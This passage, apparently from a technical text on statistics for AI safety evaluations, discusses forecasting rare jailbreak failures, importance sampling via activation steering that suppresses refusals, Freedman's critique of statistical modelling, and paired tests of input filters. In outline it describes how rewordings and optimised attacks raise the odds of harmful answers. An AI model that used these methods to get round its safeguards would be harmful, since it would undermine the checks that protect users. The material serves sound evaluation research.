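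(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After a million clean tests, the chance of a billion clean uses is therefore about 0.1%. A more optimistic prior would raise this figure, but the confidence would come from the prior, not the tests. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice and the system's structure. They concluded that combining it with test results helps, but not enough to demonstrate extremely low failure rates for complex software.

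### Forecasting the worst prompt

AI evaluators have an advantage over the aircraft engineers because they can often measure how close a model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the elicitation probability (the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour in one attempt). A prompt that the model refused may have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion, and this difference is informative even if the test recorded no failures. Jones and colleagues extrapolate to more prompts, whereas Feng and colleagues extrapolated to more attempts on the same prompts.

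They want to know the highest elicitation probability among *n* future prompts. The method has four steps:

1. The evaluator measures the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt and converts it to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
2. The evaluator takes the ten highest scores and estimates for each the share *S* of all prompts that score higher.
3. The evaluator fits a straight line, log *S* = *aψ* + *b*, to those ten points.
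4. To forecast the worst of *n* prompts, the evaluator finds the score at which the line gives *S* = 1/*n* and converts it back to a probability.

The straight line implies that −log *p* for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 has 1%. Then −log *p* falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. The second column below continues this pattern, and the other two show different curves through the same two measurements.

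| Number of prompts | Straight line in *ψ* | Probability rises tenfold each time | Probability levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 10% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 100% | 1% |

The forecast therefore depends on the assumption about the tail, the distribution of the highest scores. Jones and colleagues support theirs with extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approaches one of three types of distribution, and a straight line follows if that type is the Gumbel distribution. They justify expecting a Gumbel distribution only by an informal analogy with how language models improve with more training. The theorem is also about the limit of very large samples, so it doesn't guarantee that the top ten of 1,000 scores are already on the line.

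### How the forecasts were checked

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological questions. For four Claude models, they used subsets of up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all settings.

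The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line fit.

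Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled full answers and checked them for a key word. The average error in that test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

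In all these tests, the evaluation prompts and the later prompts came from the same generator. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how real attackers may adapt to the model. Their largest extrapolations covered three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would cover six.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts from WildChat with a toxicity label. Their risk score was the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with 250 test prompts and 2,050 later ones, it was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). They chose that example to illustrate a large error, so it isn't typical.

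They trace such errors to two assumptions. The first is that the tail stays straight up to the size of the deployment, which is false for several common distributions, including the bell curve. The second is that the test set includes the kinds of prompt that produce the highest scores in deployment. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Without any attacks in the test set, the line describes only ordinary prompts, and fitting a better curve to the same scores wouldn't help if they carry no information about the attacks.

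Schwarzer and Niekum also show that the standard way of fitting the line tends to make forecasts too high when the tail really is straight. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The upward bias is not a dependable safety margin, because the error from leaving a kind of prompt out of the sample can easily outweigh it.

They propose training the model until its tail is easier to forecast. In the experiment with optimised attacks, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst risk. But they warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, and they recommend checking the model with measures that training never used.

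### Making rare failures common

Direct sampling can't distinguish between very small probabilities. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when the true probability is far below 1/*n*, the observed rate is almost always zero, whether that probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Several newer methods make failures more frequent and then correct the estimate for the increase.

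In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse, then sample answers from the altered version. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the altered one. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model will contain about 50 harmful ones. Each counts as 0.001 of a failure, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who sampled 500 answers from the original model would see no failures 95% of the time.

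On five open models, this method generally matched estimates from 10,000 direct samples per prompt while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out prompts with no harmful answers in the 10,000 direct samples, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest failures. The method can also give an estimate that is too low, with no sign of a problem. This happens when the altered model rarely gives a kind of harmful answer that the original gives, because the sample will usually miss it.

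A precise estimate for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different one. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings. They also successfully forecast the worst case on unseen prompts, but they split the rewordings at random. Nearly every request therefore had versions in both the data used to make the forecast and the data used to test it, so the test doesn't show whether the forecast would work for new requests.

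*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates rare failure rates by extrapolating from conditions that make failures more common. The method compares a model's word probabilities before and after safety training, uses the difference to raise the failure rate, and measures how quickly the rate changes. It then uses that slope to estimate the original rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 labelled runs, the method estimated rates as low as one in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of runs to measure directly.

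Outside evaluators often can't alter a model or read its word probabilities. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's answers. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, generates variations that are at least as severe, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the worst 10%, and 30% of the final prompts reach the failure threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%.

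Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. But the probability refers to prompts that a program assembles from random numbers and another model's vocabulary, and changing that model changes the result. They warn that their figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often such answers occur in deployment.

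## Freedman's critique of assumption-driven models

Forecasting a model's worst prompt required an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail, and correcting for related prompts often required a correlation estimate taken from elsewhere. David Freedman (1938–2008), a mathematical statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, spent much of his career criticizing researchers who fill gaps in their data with assumptions like these. He wrote about schools, disease and the census, not AI, and his critique applies to some claims about failure rates much better than to others.

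### Regression and path models

A regression model describes how one quantity varies with others. In *As Others See Us* (1987), Freedman asks how much education raises income. Suppose a large random sample of people fits this equation well:

log(income) = *a* + *b* × education + error

Education is measured in years, the error term stands for everything else that affects income, and *b* is 0.05. Each extra year of school is then associated with about 5% more income.

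A regression of income on education can fairly summarize a sample, but the claim that another year of school would raise somebody's income by 5% needs a theory of how the data arose. Freedman describes that theory with a box of numbered tickets. In his description, nature assigns each person some years of schooling, computes *a* + *b* × education, and adds the number on a ticket drawn at random from the box. The box must be the same whatever a person's schooling, and the draws must be independent. He calls this the "as-if-by-experiment" assumption.

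The assumption is probably false in this example. Children from richer families tend to stay in school longer and might earn more anyway, so *b* includes part of the effect of family background. A researcher can add family background to the equation, but age, sex and ability may matter too, and the researcher can't tell from the data when the list is complete.

A path model is a set of linked regressions. Freedman's main example comes from Keith Hope, who compared schooling and careers in Scotland and the United States. In Hope's model, a boy's IQ and his father's occupation affect his education, and all three affect his later occupation. The estimated direct effect of education on occupation was 0.47, meaning that one standard deviation more education goes with 0.47 standard deviations more occupational status. In an earlier version with two more variables, personality and qualifications,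 the estimate was 0.23.

A researcher chooses the variables and the arrows before the calculation starts. The calculation then estimates the strength of each arrow on the assumption that those choices are correct, so it can't show which set of choices is right.

### Snow and the water companies

Freedman thought researchers could sometimes draw causal conclusions without an experiment. His favourite example is John Snow's work on cholera in Victorian London, which Freedman describes in his 1991 essay "Statistical Models and Shoe Leather", reprinted in *Statistical Models and Causal Inference*.

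Snow suspected that sewage in drinking water spread cholera. In 1852 the Lambeth water company moved its intake on the Thames upstream of the main sewage outlets, while the Southwark and Vauxhall company left its intake where it was. In part of London both companies had pipes in the same streets, and neighbouring houses often had different suppliers because of an owner's decision years earlier. Both companies supplied rich and poor households. During the epidemic of 1853–54, Snow found out which company supplied each house where somebody had died of cholera.

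| Supplier | Houses | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 37 |

The table has no standard errors, but the gap between the companies is so large that they would hardly matter. The simple formula, which treats each death as a separate house, puts the gap at about 29 standard errors. That formula is wrong here because cholera is infectious, so the deaths were not independent. But even if dependence made the true standard error five times as large, the gap would still be nearly six standard errors. The main threat to the comparison was some other difference between the two groups of customers, and a large one was unlikely because the companies' pipes were intermingled.

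Freedman contrasts this with a 1980 study of asbestos in drinking water around San Francisco. The researchers used regression to compare cancer rates in 722 small districts, and concluded that asbestos fibres caused lung cancer. They calculated that if asbestos had no effect, the chance of so strong a pattern in white men was below 0.001. However, they estimated that a hundredfold increase in fibres raised the risk by only 5%, and they found no effect in women. They also had no data on smoking, which multiplies the risk of lung cancer by ten or more. Because they had run over 200 equations, Freedman estimates that the chance of at least one such result was closer to 0.20.

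Regression can complement legwork like Snow's. In *Causality in the Time of Cholera*, Coleman applies modern regression methods to Snow's data and finds that they strengthen Snow's conclusion. This shows that regression can be useful when the data come from something close to an experiment, but not that it could have replaced Snow's search for such data. Freedman did not reject regression entirely. His view of its use in causal arguments lay somewhere between "sometimes works in the hands of skillful practitioners" and "might work, but it hasn't yet".

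### The argument in five steps

Across the 1987 and 1991 papers and his 2001 paper with Richard Berk, Freedman's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A standard error comes from a model of how chance produced the data.
2. Researchers seldom show that their data arose in the way the model assumes.
3. When an assumption is false, the data may not reveal it.
4. Statistical adjustments for a false assumption bring in new assumptions.
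5. A model's conclusions therefore deserve belief only if established theory supports its assumptions, or if its predictions survive tests against new facts.

### Where the standard error comes from

Berk and Freedman illustrate the first step with a case of possible racial discrimination. Of 1,084 people on probation in one district, 34% were black, but of the 119 whom officers cited for breaking the rules, 45% were. The usual formula gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so the 11-point gap is about 2.4 standard errors. A court might treat that as evidence of bias.

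That standard error assumes that, without discrimination, citing people would be like drawing 119 names at random. But officers who have just cited one person may supervise the next more strictly. In the simpler of the two simulations of such behaviour, the true standard error was about 50% larger than the formula's. With that correction, the gap would be only 1.6 standard errors, which is not statistically significant by the usual test, so this calculation couldn't establish that the officers were biased, though they might have been.

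The best objection is that some standard errors come from an actual procedure, not a hypothetical model. If a program draws 200 prompts at random from a log, that draw justifies the standard error formula. Freedman agreed, and he and Berk recommend probability sampling wherever possible, so the first step is a problem only for data not drawn at random.

Bayesians can reply that the error term describes their own uncertainty, so no box of tickets has to exist. Freedman answers that they still have to agree on the equation, and that economists, for example, have used many different equations and often changed them. Similarly, putting a prior on a failure rate doesn't turn ten rewordings of one request into ten separate pieces of evidence.

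### Whether researchers justify their assumptions

The second step is a claim about what researchers do, and Freedman's evidence for it is weak. For the 1991 essay, he looked through three leading social science journals and discussed three papers from 1987–88 that he considered typical. Those papers are a convenience sample, and he admits that there is no established way to evaluate a whole field.

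Freedman's critics mostly argued that researchers could do better without giving up the method. Muthen's *Response to Freedman's Critique of Path Analysis* (1987) called for better training in its use, and Bentler's *Structural Modeling and the Scientific Method* (1987) also responded in the same journal issue. Bullock, Harlow and Mulaik (1994) reviewed the criticisms of structural models, the family that includes path models, and argued that such models can support tentative causal conclusions when the study design is careful enough. According to Freedman, himself a party to the dispute, nobody in the 1987 discussion disputed his technical analysis or produced even one serious example of success, which would have been an effective reply.

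A more general defence is that all models are approximations. Freedman accepts this and asks how large the errors are compared with the conclusion. Hope's conclusions about Scotland and the United States depended on small differences between coefficients, which the choice of variables could easily have produced.

Some approximations in safety statistics meet this standard. The normal distribution is never exactly right for a count of failures, but anyone can calculate the error, which is negligible for 12 failures in 200 independent tests. Calculating the error from assuming independence requires knowing how the prompts were produced.

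Freedman accepts that false assumptions can lead to true conclusions, but he argues that a researcher who doesn't believe the assumptions can't offer them as a reason to believe the conclusion.

### Failures that the data don't reveal

Simple checks can expose some false assumptions. Suppose *X* takes values evenly spread between −1 and 1, and *Y* is exactly *X*². A straight-line regression gives a slope of zero, which wrongly suggests that changing *X* does nothing to *Y*. A graph of the data would reveal the curve. Freedman complained that path analysts seldom made such checks.

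Independence is much harder to check. *Statistical Models and Causal Inference* (2009) includes Freedman's theorem that no test for every possible kind of dependence can guarantee a better chance of detecting it than the test's own false alarm rate. If a test wrongly rejects independence 5% of the time when the data are independent, there is some dependent process that the test will miss about 95% of the time. The simulation in which a probation officer looks back at a random earlier case is a mild example of dependence that is hard to detect.

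An evaluator can object that this theorem covers every mathematically possible process, while real prompts have only a few likely sources of dependence, such as a shared template, request or author. A test for one of these can be powerful if there are enough groups to compare. But the evaluator needs records of how people made the prompts to know which grouping to test.

### Adjusting for false assumptions

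When errors in a series of measurements are related, researchers often assume that each error is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a new random part, and that these new parts are independent of one another. Berk and Freedman think this only adds a technical layer, because researchers are still assuming independence, now for the new parts instead of the errors themselves.

Freedman and Kenneth Wachter analysed a much larger example, the US census. After the 2000 census, the Census Bureau interviewed residents of 25,000 sample blocks to estimate how many people the census had missed. It divided the population into 448 groups by characteristics such as age, race and home ownership, and calculated a correction factor for each group. Applying those factors to all seven million blocks would have meant assuming that the census missed the same share of a group everywhere. Freedman and Wachter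 argued that census data strongly contradicted this assumption, and that an adjustment could easily add more error than it removed.

The correction for judge errors can fail in the same way. In Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen on biology questions, the judge's raw labels put the better model behind, and a correction that assumed equal judge errors for both models put it further behind.

Berk and Freedman therefore advise researchers not to rely on adjustments after the fact to remove dependence. This advice has a serious weakness, because the unadjusted formula also makes an assumption, namely that the correlation is zero. For 200 prompts made from 20 requests with ten wordings each, zero is one of the least plausible values. With 12 failures, the margin of error depends on the correlation *r* between wordings of the same request:

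| Assumed *r* | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 points |
| 0.3 | 6.3 points |
| 0.7 | 8.9 points |

Reporting 3.3 points despite knowing about the rewordings is no more cautious than reporting 6.3. Berk and Freedman might say that neither figure deserves much trust. For researchers who insist on reporting a standard error, they suggest a sensitivity analysis like the one in this table, provided it reflects what is known about how the data arose. They warn that "fictional sensitivity analysis will produce fictional results".

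Freedman also criticized "robust" standard errors, which include clustered standard errors. He argued that they make little difference if a regression model is nearly right, and that they measure the precision of a meaningless number if it is badly wrong. The second half of this criticism doesn't apply to a plain failure rate, because the average over a defined set or population of prompts has a clear meaning whatever the pattern of dependence. Clustered standard errors for a rate still need enough independent clusters, but they are easier to justify than those for the regressions Freedman had in mind.

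### Which tests count

Regression began when Carl Friedrich Gauss used least squares to predict where the asteroid Ceres would reappear after astronomers had lost track of it near the Sun. Newton's theory gave him the equations, earlier astronomers had studied the errors in their measurements, and observations confirmed his prediction. Freedman says that social scientists using path models usually lack all three advantages.

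Freedman didn't count every statistical check as a real test. In the 1980s, researchers compared regression estimates of the benefits of job training with the results of randomized experiments. The regressions often gave wrong answers, and nobody knew how to tell in advance which ones would. James Heckman and Joseph Hotz replied in 1989 that standard tests of a model's assumptions could reject the bad ones. Freedman counted 24 models they had fitted to data on women receiving welfare, and 32 for high school dropouts. He would have been more impressed by one model that passed on 24 sets of data. Heckman and Hotz also already had the experimental answers, so their success didn't show that the tests would pick the right model when the answer was unknown.

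Accurate predictions don't fully validate a model either. Freedman noted in a survey of economic forecasting that rival groups made similar forecasts but often disagreed sharply about the effects of a policy change. Most of those groups must have been wrong about policy, however good their forecasts were. Likewise, a model that predicts next month's failure rate may be useless for deciding whether a new filter would lower it.

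The most practical objection is that people have to make decisions. In the title of his comment on the 1991 essay, Hubert Blalock asked whether there were any constructive alternatives to causal modelling. William Mason, another commentator, took nearly the opposite view and said in his title that Freedman was right as far as he went, but that matters were worse. Freedman had no general alternative, but he rejected the idea that a model is valuable because decision-makers find it useful, since they may like it only because it appears to answer their question.

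A developer deciding whether to release a system can't wait for a perfect theory of jailbreaks. Even if the developer rejects the statistical model and the confidence interval turns out to be meaningless, the failure counts, the prompts and the way people chose them are still evidence.

### Causal assumptions in a graph

Freedman (1997), in *From Association to Causation via Regression*, complained that the mathematics of causal models tends to obscure their assumptions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a graphical method that makes many of these assumptions visible. In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption because it rules out a direct effect.

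Suppose safety training changes what a model says and makes its answers shorter, and a judge flags short answers less often. The graph has arrows from training to length, from length to flags, and directly from training to flags. A developer might want to know the direct effect of training on flags, apart from its effect through length.

Freedman found this kind of question puzzling in 1987. He wrote that to measure a direct effect, researchers must imagine changing the first variable while holding the middle one fixed, but changing the first also changes the middle one. Pearl's framework resolves the puzzle, at least where somebody could carry out the intervention, by defining fixing a variable as setting it from outside and removing the arrows that lead into it. For example, the evaluator could cut every answer to 100 words before the judge sees it. Training then no longer affects length,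 so any remaining difference in flags is the direct effect of training. Cutting answers can also remove harmful content, so the evaluator would need to check that only length changed.

A graph can also have consequences that data can test. If training affected flags only through length, and no hidden factor influenced both length and flags, answers of equal length would be flagged at the same rate whether or not the model was trained. A difference would show that the graph was wrong. But the data can't always show which arrow is missing or whether a hidden factor exists.

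Freedman objected that researchers can rarely rule out enough arrows in a causal graph in advance, and that fitting a graph to data can't replace knowledge of how the data arose. Pearl's method also starts from causal assumptions rather than deriving them from correlations alone. Freedman and Pearl disagree mainly about how often people know enough to draw the graph. An evaluator who wrote the test software knows a good deal about which step affects which, much more than outsiders comparing two companies' models.

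### Rates, intervals and causes in safety tests

Much of Freedman's critique doesn't apply to a plain failure rate. He pointed out that people can report a baseball player's batting average without adopting a theory of probability. Similarly, reporting that "12 of these 200 answers were failures" requires correct labels but no model of chance. Omitted variables and assumptions of linearity don't matter here, because the count isn't a claim about what caused the failures.

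A confidence interval relies only on the claims about sampling and independence in the first four steps of the argument. How strong those claims must be depends on whether the interval describes the same 200 prompts or a wider class of prompts.

More of Freedman's critique applies to causal claims. Suppose a developer reports that refusal training cut the failure rate from 10% to 6%, but the two figures come from different versions of a model tested at different times. The newer version may also have more knowledge or a new system prompt, or a different judge may have scored it. Even if both confidence intervals are valid, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

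Evaluators can control their comparisons more tightly than the researchers Freedman criticized could. Hope couldn't send the same boy through two school systems, but an evaluator can send the same prompt to two versions of a model, in random order, and use the same judge for both. A developer can also build two versions that differ only in their refusal training, so the evaluator doesn't need a regression to adjust for other differences.

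That advantage disappears when the systems being compared already exist and differ in many ways. Rerunning a test on two companies' products can show which one fails more often on those prompts, but not which of the companies' decisions caused the difference.

### Regressions across models

Researchers sometimes collect results for many models and ask whether failure rates fall with size, release date or the amount of safety training. This closely resembles Freedman's education example, with models in place of people.

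Suppose a researcher has results for 12 models from two developers. Developer A used 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000 safety-training examples for its models, with two models at each level, and all six fail 4% of the time. Developer B used 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 examples, again with two models at each level, and all six fail 16% of the time. A regression on all 12 gives

failure rate = 20.8% − 3.6 points × thousands of examples

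The 95% interval for the reduction per thousand examples is 1.5 to 5.7 points, so the result looks significant. But within each developer's models, more examples make no difference. Developer A might just have a better input filter. If so, a third developer who bought another thousand examples because of this regression would waste the money.

Adding the developer to the equation would fix this example, just as adding family background might fix Freedman's. In practice, the models would also differ in training data, instructions and test date, and companies keep many of these details secret. A regression on 12 models can't separate the effects of more than a few such factors.

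The models are not independent either. Models from one developer often share data, code and staff, and some are modified copies of others. If the errors of six models from one developer have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect for a comparison between developers is 3.5, and the 12 models provide about as much information as three or four independent ones. The correlation would be nearly impossible to estimate from two developers.

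Even an accurate description of one set of models may not carry over to another. Freedman shows that a correlation depends on how much the explanatory variable varies in the data. Suppose a one-unit increase in some measure of capability always changes a safety score by one point, and other influences have a standard deviation of one point. The correlation between capability and the score is about 0.45 among models whose capability has a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 0.89 among models whose capability has a standard deviation of 2. Two researchers could therefore report very different correlations for the same relationship merely because one included more small, old models.

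### NIST's mixed models

The report that Keller and colleagues wrote for NIST recommends a more elaborate model for benchmark results, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). In its simplest form, the chance *p* that a given AI model gets a given question right follows

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = model effect + question effect

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. Each AI model has its own fixed effect, and the question effects are a random sample from a bell curve. "Mixed" refers to the combination of fixed and random effects. For a safety test, *p* would be the chance of a failure.

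Fitting the GLMM to 22 language models on three benchmarks gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the simpler methods. It also showed differences that a plain average does not. For example, NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems, one involving tables of data and the other about the validity of logical arguments, on which the tested models scored about 83% on average. On the table problems, the models answered repeated questions more consistently than on the logic problems, but their performance varied more from question to question. An evaluator could use the same method to distinguish a system that always fails on a few prompts from one that occasionally fails on many.

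The precision has a price, which NIST acknowledges. GLMMs need more assumptions than the simpler methods, and NIST claims the advantage only for models that are "well specified", meaning that their assumptions fit the data. At least three of those assumptions could fail in jailbreak tests:

- The prompts have to be a random sample from a wider class, as they do for the simpler estimate of generalized accuracy.
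- Their effects have to follow a bell curve. If 90 prompts never cause a failure and ten cause one 60% of the time, no bell curve comes close.
- In the simple form, a prompt that is more dangerous for one model has to be more dangerous for all of them, in the same ratio of odds. Suppose the first model fails on prompt A 10% of the time and on prompt B 30%. If the second model fails on A 30% of the time, the equation implies that it fails on B 62% of the time. A developer who had patched the second model against B would break this assumption.

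An evaluator can relax the last assumption by adding a term for each combination of model and prompt, but estimating those terms takes repeated runs and another assumption about how they vary. Selecting prompts at random wouldn't make the equation true either. Freedman showed that random assignment in experiments likewise doesn't justify logistic regression, a simpler relative of this model. He also showed that the usual estimates can be wrong even in very large samples.

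NIST tested the method on simulated and real benchmark data. Simulations can show how well a method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether a real benchmark meets them. On the real data, the GLMM and the simpler method gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy. This is reassuring about the estimates but doesn't establish that the narrower interval is right, because two methods can agree on an average while one of them understates the uncertainty.

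NIST notes that the fitted model also provides some ways to check its assumptions. The estimated difficulties can reveal a lopsided distribution or a faulty question, which makes a GLMM easier to correct than the path models Freedman reviewed. They can't show whether the questions represent the wider class, because questions left out of the test have no estimates.

### Hierarchical models for small tests

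In 2025 Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute introduced HiBayES, a framework and software package for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models, which group data at several levels. For example, attempts may be grouped by task, and tasks by wider domain. HiBayES is meant partly for expensive tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, where separate estimates would be very imprecise. A hierarchical model also uses data from the other groups when estimating each small group.

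A simplified example shows how the borrowing works. Suppose an evaluator has tested a system on many kinds of attack, and the failure rates for the different kinds follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, which has an average of 5%. On a new kind of attack, the system fails in four of ten tests. The updated estimate is

(1 + 4) / (1 + 19 + 10) = 5/30, or about 17%

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
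|---|---|---|
| New attack alone, Wilson | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| Combined with earlier attacks | 17% | 6% to 32% |

If the new attack is a random draw from the same distribution as the earlier ones, the combined estimate is better. In that case, the four failures in ten were probably bad luck, and the shorter interval will contain the true failure rate 95% of the time on average.

But the new attack may use an idea that none of the earlier ones did. Suppose its true failure rate is 40%. Under the Beta distribution, a rate that high has about a 1-in-16,000 chance. If evaluators repeatedly ran ten tests of this attack, their combined "95%" intervals would contain the true rate only about 5% of the time. A full hierarchical model would also use the new result to revise the Beta distribution, which would reduce the error but might not remove it. Assuming that the census missed the same share of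 a group everywhere was a stricter form of this borrowing from other cases.

Freedman's second step therefore matters most in small tests, where the method is most attractive. If the evaluator has only ten results for the new attack, the results from earlier attacks largely determine the estimate, so the evaluator needs a reason to think that the new attack resembles the earlier ones. The earlier results would hardly affect the estimate if there were 1,000 for the new attack.

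Luettgau and colleagues include formal comparisons between candidate models, which help an evaluator drop a model structure that fits poorly. But these comparisons rank the candidates on the data in hand, and all the candidates may share the same false assumption about new attacks. Berk and Freedman make a similar point about cross-validation, in which researchers build a model on one part of their data and test it on the rest. They think it gives some protection against fitting chance patterns, but say it can't show whether a result would hold in another study.

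A harder test is to use the hierarchical model to predict results for new kinds of attack before anyone runs them. An evaluator could ask other people to write attacks of 20 new kinds, publish a 95% prediction interval for each observed failure rate, run the attacks, and count how many rates miss their intervals. If the intervals were accurate and the misses independent, four or more misses would happen less than 2% of the time.

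## Randomised comparison, replication and bounds

An evaluator can find out whether a safeguard works on a given set of prompts by running them with and without it. The prompts don't need to be a random sample. If the evaluator tosses a coin to set the order of the runs, the probabilities in the calculation come from the coin toss rather than from an assumption. Claims about other prompts need more evidence, such as a repeat of the test with new material. Where there is no data, the evaluator can still work out how high or low the failure rate could be.

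### The same prompts with and without a filter

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new input filter makes a model safer. An evaluator runs each of 100 harmful prompts once without the filter and once with it, and the same judge labels all 200 answers.

| | Fails with the filter | Passes with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without the filter | 20 prompts | 14 prompts |
| Passes without the filter | 4 prompts | 62 prompts |

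With the filter, the failure rate drops from 34% to 24%. An analyst who treats these as two independent measurements adds their variances and gets a standard error of 6.4 points for the difference. The 95% interval for the reduction is then −2.5 to 22.5 points, so the filter might have no effect.

That calculation ignores the fact that both rates come from the same prompts. Miller recommends pairing, which means subtracting one result from the other on each prompt and working with the differences *dᵢ*:

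standard error = √(Var(*d*) / *n*)

Here *d* is 1 for the 14 prompts that fail only without the filter, −1 for the four that fail only with it, and 0 for the other 82. Its variance is 0.18 − 0.10² = 0.17, so the standard error is √(0.17/100), or 4.1 points. The interval narrows to between 1.9 and 18.1 points, which excludes zero.

Pairing reduces the variance by 2Cov(*x*_A, *x*_B)/*n*, where *x*_A and *x*_B are a prompt's chances of failure under the two conditions, so it helps most when the same prompts are likely to fail under both. Miller gives an example where these chances have a correlation of 0.5 and there is no other source of variance. He says pairing cuts the variance by a third, but the formula gives a half.

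Readers can't pair the results if a developer publishes only two percentages. Miller asks developers to report the average difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two sets of scores.

### A test for these prompts only

The paired interval still treats the 100 prompts as random draws from a wider class. A sign test doesn't require this assumption and uses only the 18 prompts whose results differ between the two conditions.

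If the filter makes no difference on these prompts, a prompt with failure probability *p* has the same chance, *p*(1 − *p*), of failing only without the filter as of failing only with it. Each of the 18 is then like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of four or fewer heads in 18 tosses is 1.5%. Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split the other way gives a two-sided *p*-value of 0.03, which means that a filter that made no difference would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time.

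It doesn't matter where the evaluator found the prompts or how similar they are. Ten wordings of one request may share a high failure probability, but the coin is fair for each of them as long as the runs are independent given the prompt. (If the model and the judge always gave the same verdict on the same input, there would be no luck to allow for, and a single changed result would prove that the filter did something.)

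Random assignment removes the need for independent runs too. Suppose the evaluator tosses a coin for each prompt to decide whether the filter is on for the first run or the second. If the filter has no effect on any result, the same runs would have failed however the coins landed, and the coins alone determine how many of the 18 failures count as "without the filter". The statistician Ronald Fisher made this argument for experiments in the 1930s. The argument holds even if the provider changes something halfway through the test, because the change is as likely to affect runs with the filter as runs without it. If the evaluator did all the unfiltered runs on Monday and all the filtered ones on Tuesday, they couldn't separate the filter's effect from the effect of anything else that changed between the two days.

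### From these prompts to new requests

Now suppose the 100 prompts are ten requests with ten wordings each. Of the 14 prompts that the filter fixed, seven are wordings of one request and seven are wordings of another. The four that it made worse are wordings of two other requests. The sign test still gives a p-value of 0.03, and the filter probably helps on these prompts. But it made two requests safer and two more dangerous, which is weak evidence about how it would affect an eleventh request.

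Miller's clustered formula, applied to the differences, gives a standard error of 9.8 points, more than twice the earlier figure. The resulting confidence interval for the filter's effect on new requests runs from a 9-point increase in the failure rate to a 29-point decrease. This interval is probably too narrow, because there are only ten clusters.

The evaluator can therefore have good evidence that the filter works on the tested prompts but poor evidence that it works in general. Attackers can also change their prompts once they notice the filter. A filter that blocks everything would score perfectly on this test, so the evaluator also needs to run harmless prompts in both conditions.

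### Prompts picked because they failed

A useless filter can look effective if the evaluator tests it only on prompts that have already made the model fail. Suppose each of 200 prompts makes a model fail half the time. The evaluator runs them once, keeps the 100 or so that failed, and runs those again with the filter. About 50 will fail, so the filter seems to have halved the failure rate. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. To avoid this mistake, the evaluator should rerun the selected prompts both with and without the filter.

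Comparisons between models have a related problem when attackers wrote the prompts to beat one of them, as with the fixed jailbreak prompts that OpenAI aimed at models older than Astra. Half of the prompts in each set came from an attacker that had supplied none of the training data. This helps show whether Astra has learned more than the habits of a single attacker, but the older models are still at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison would give an attacker the same budget to look for weaknesses in each model.

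### Changing one thing in the prompt

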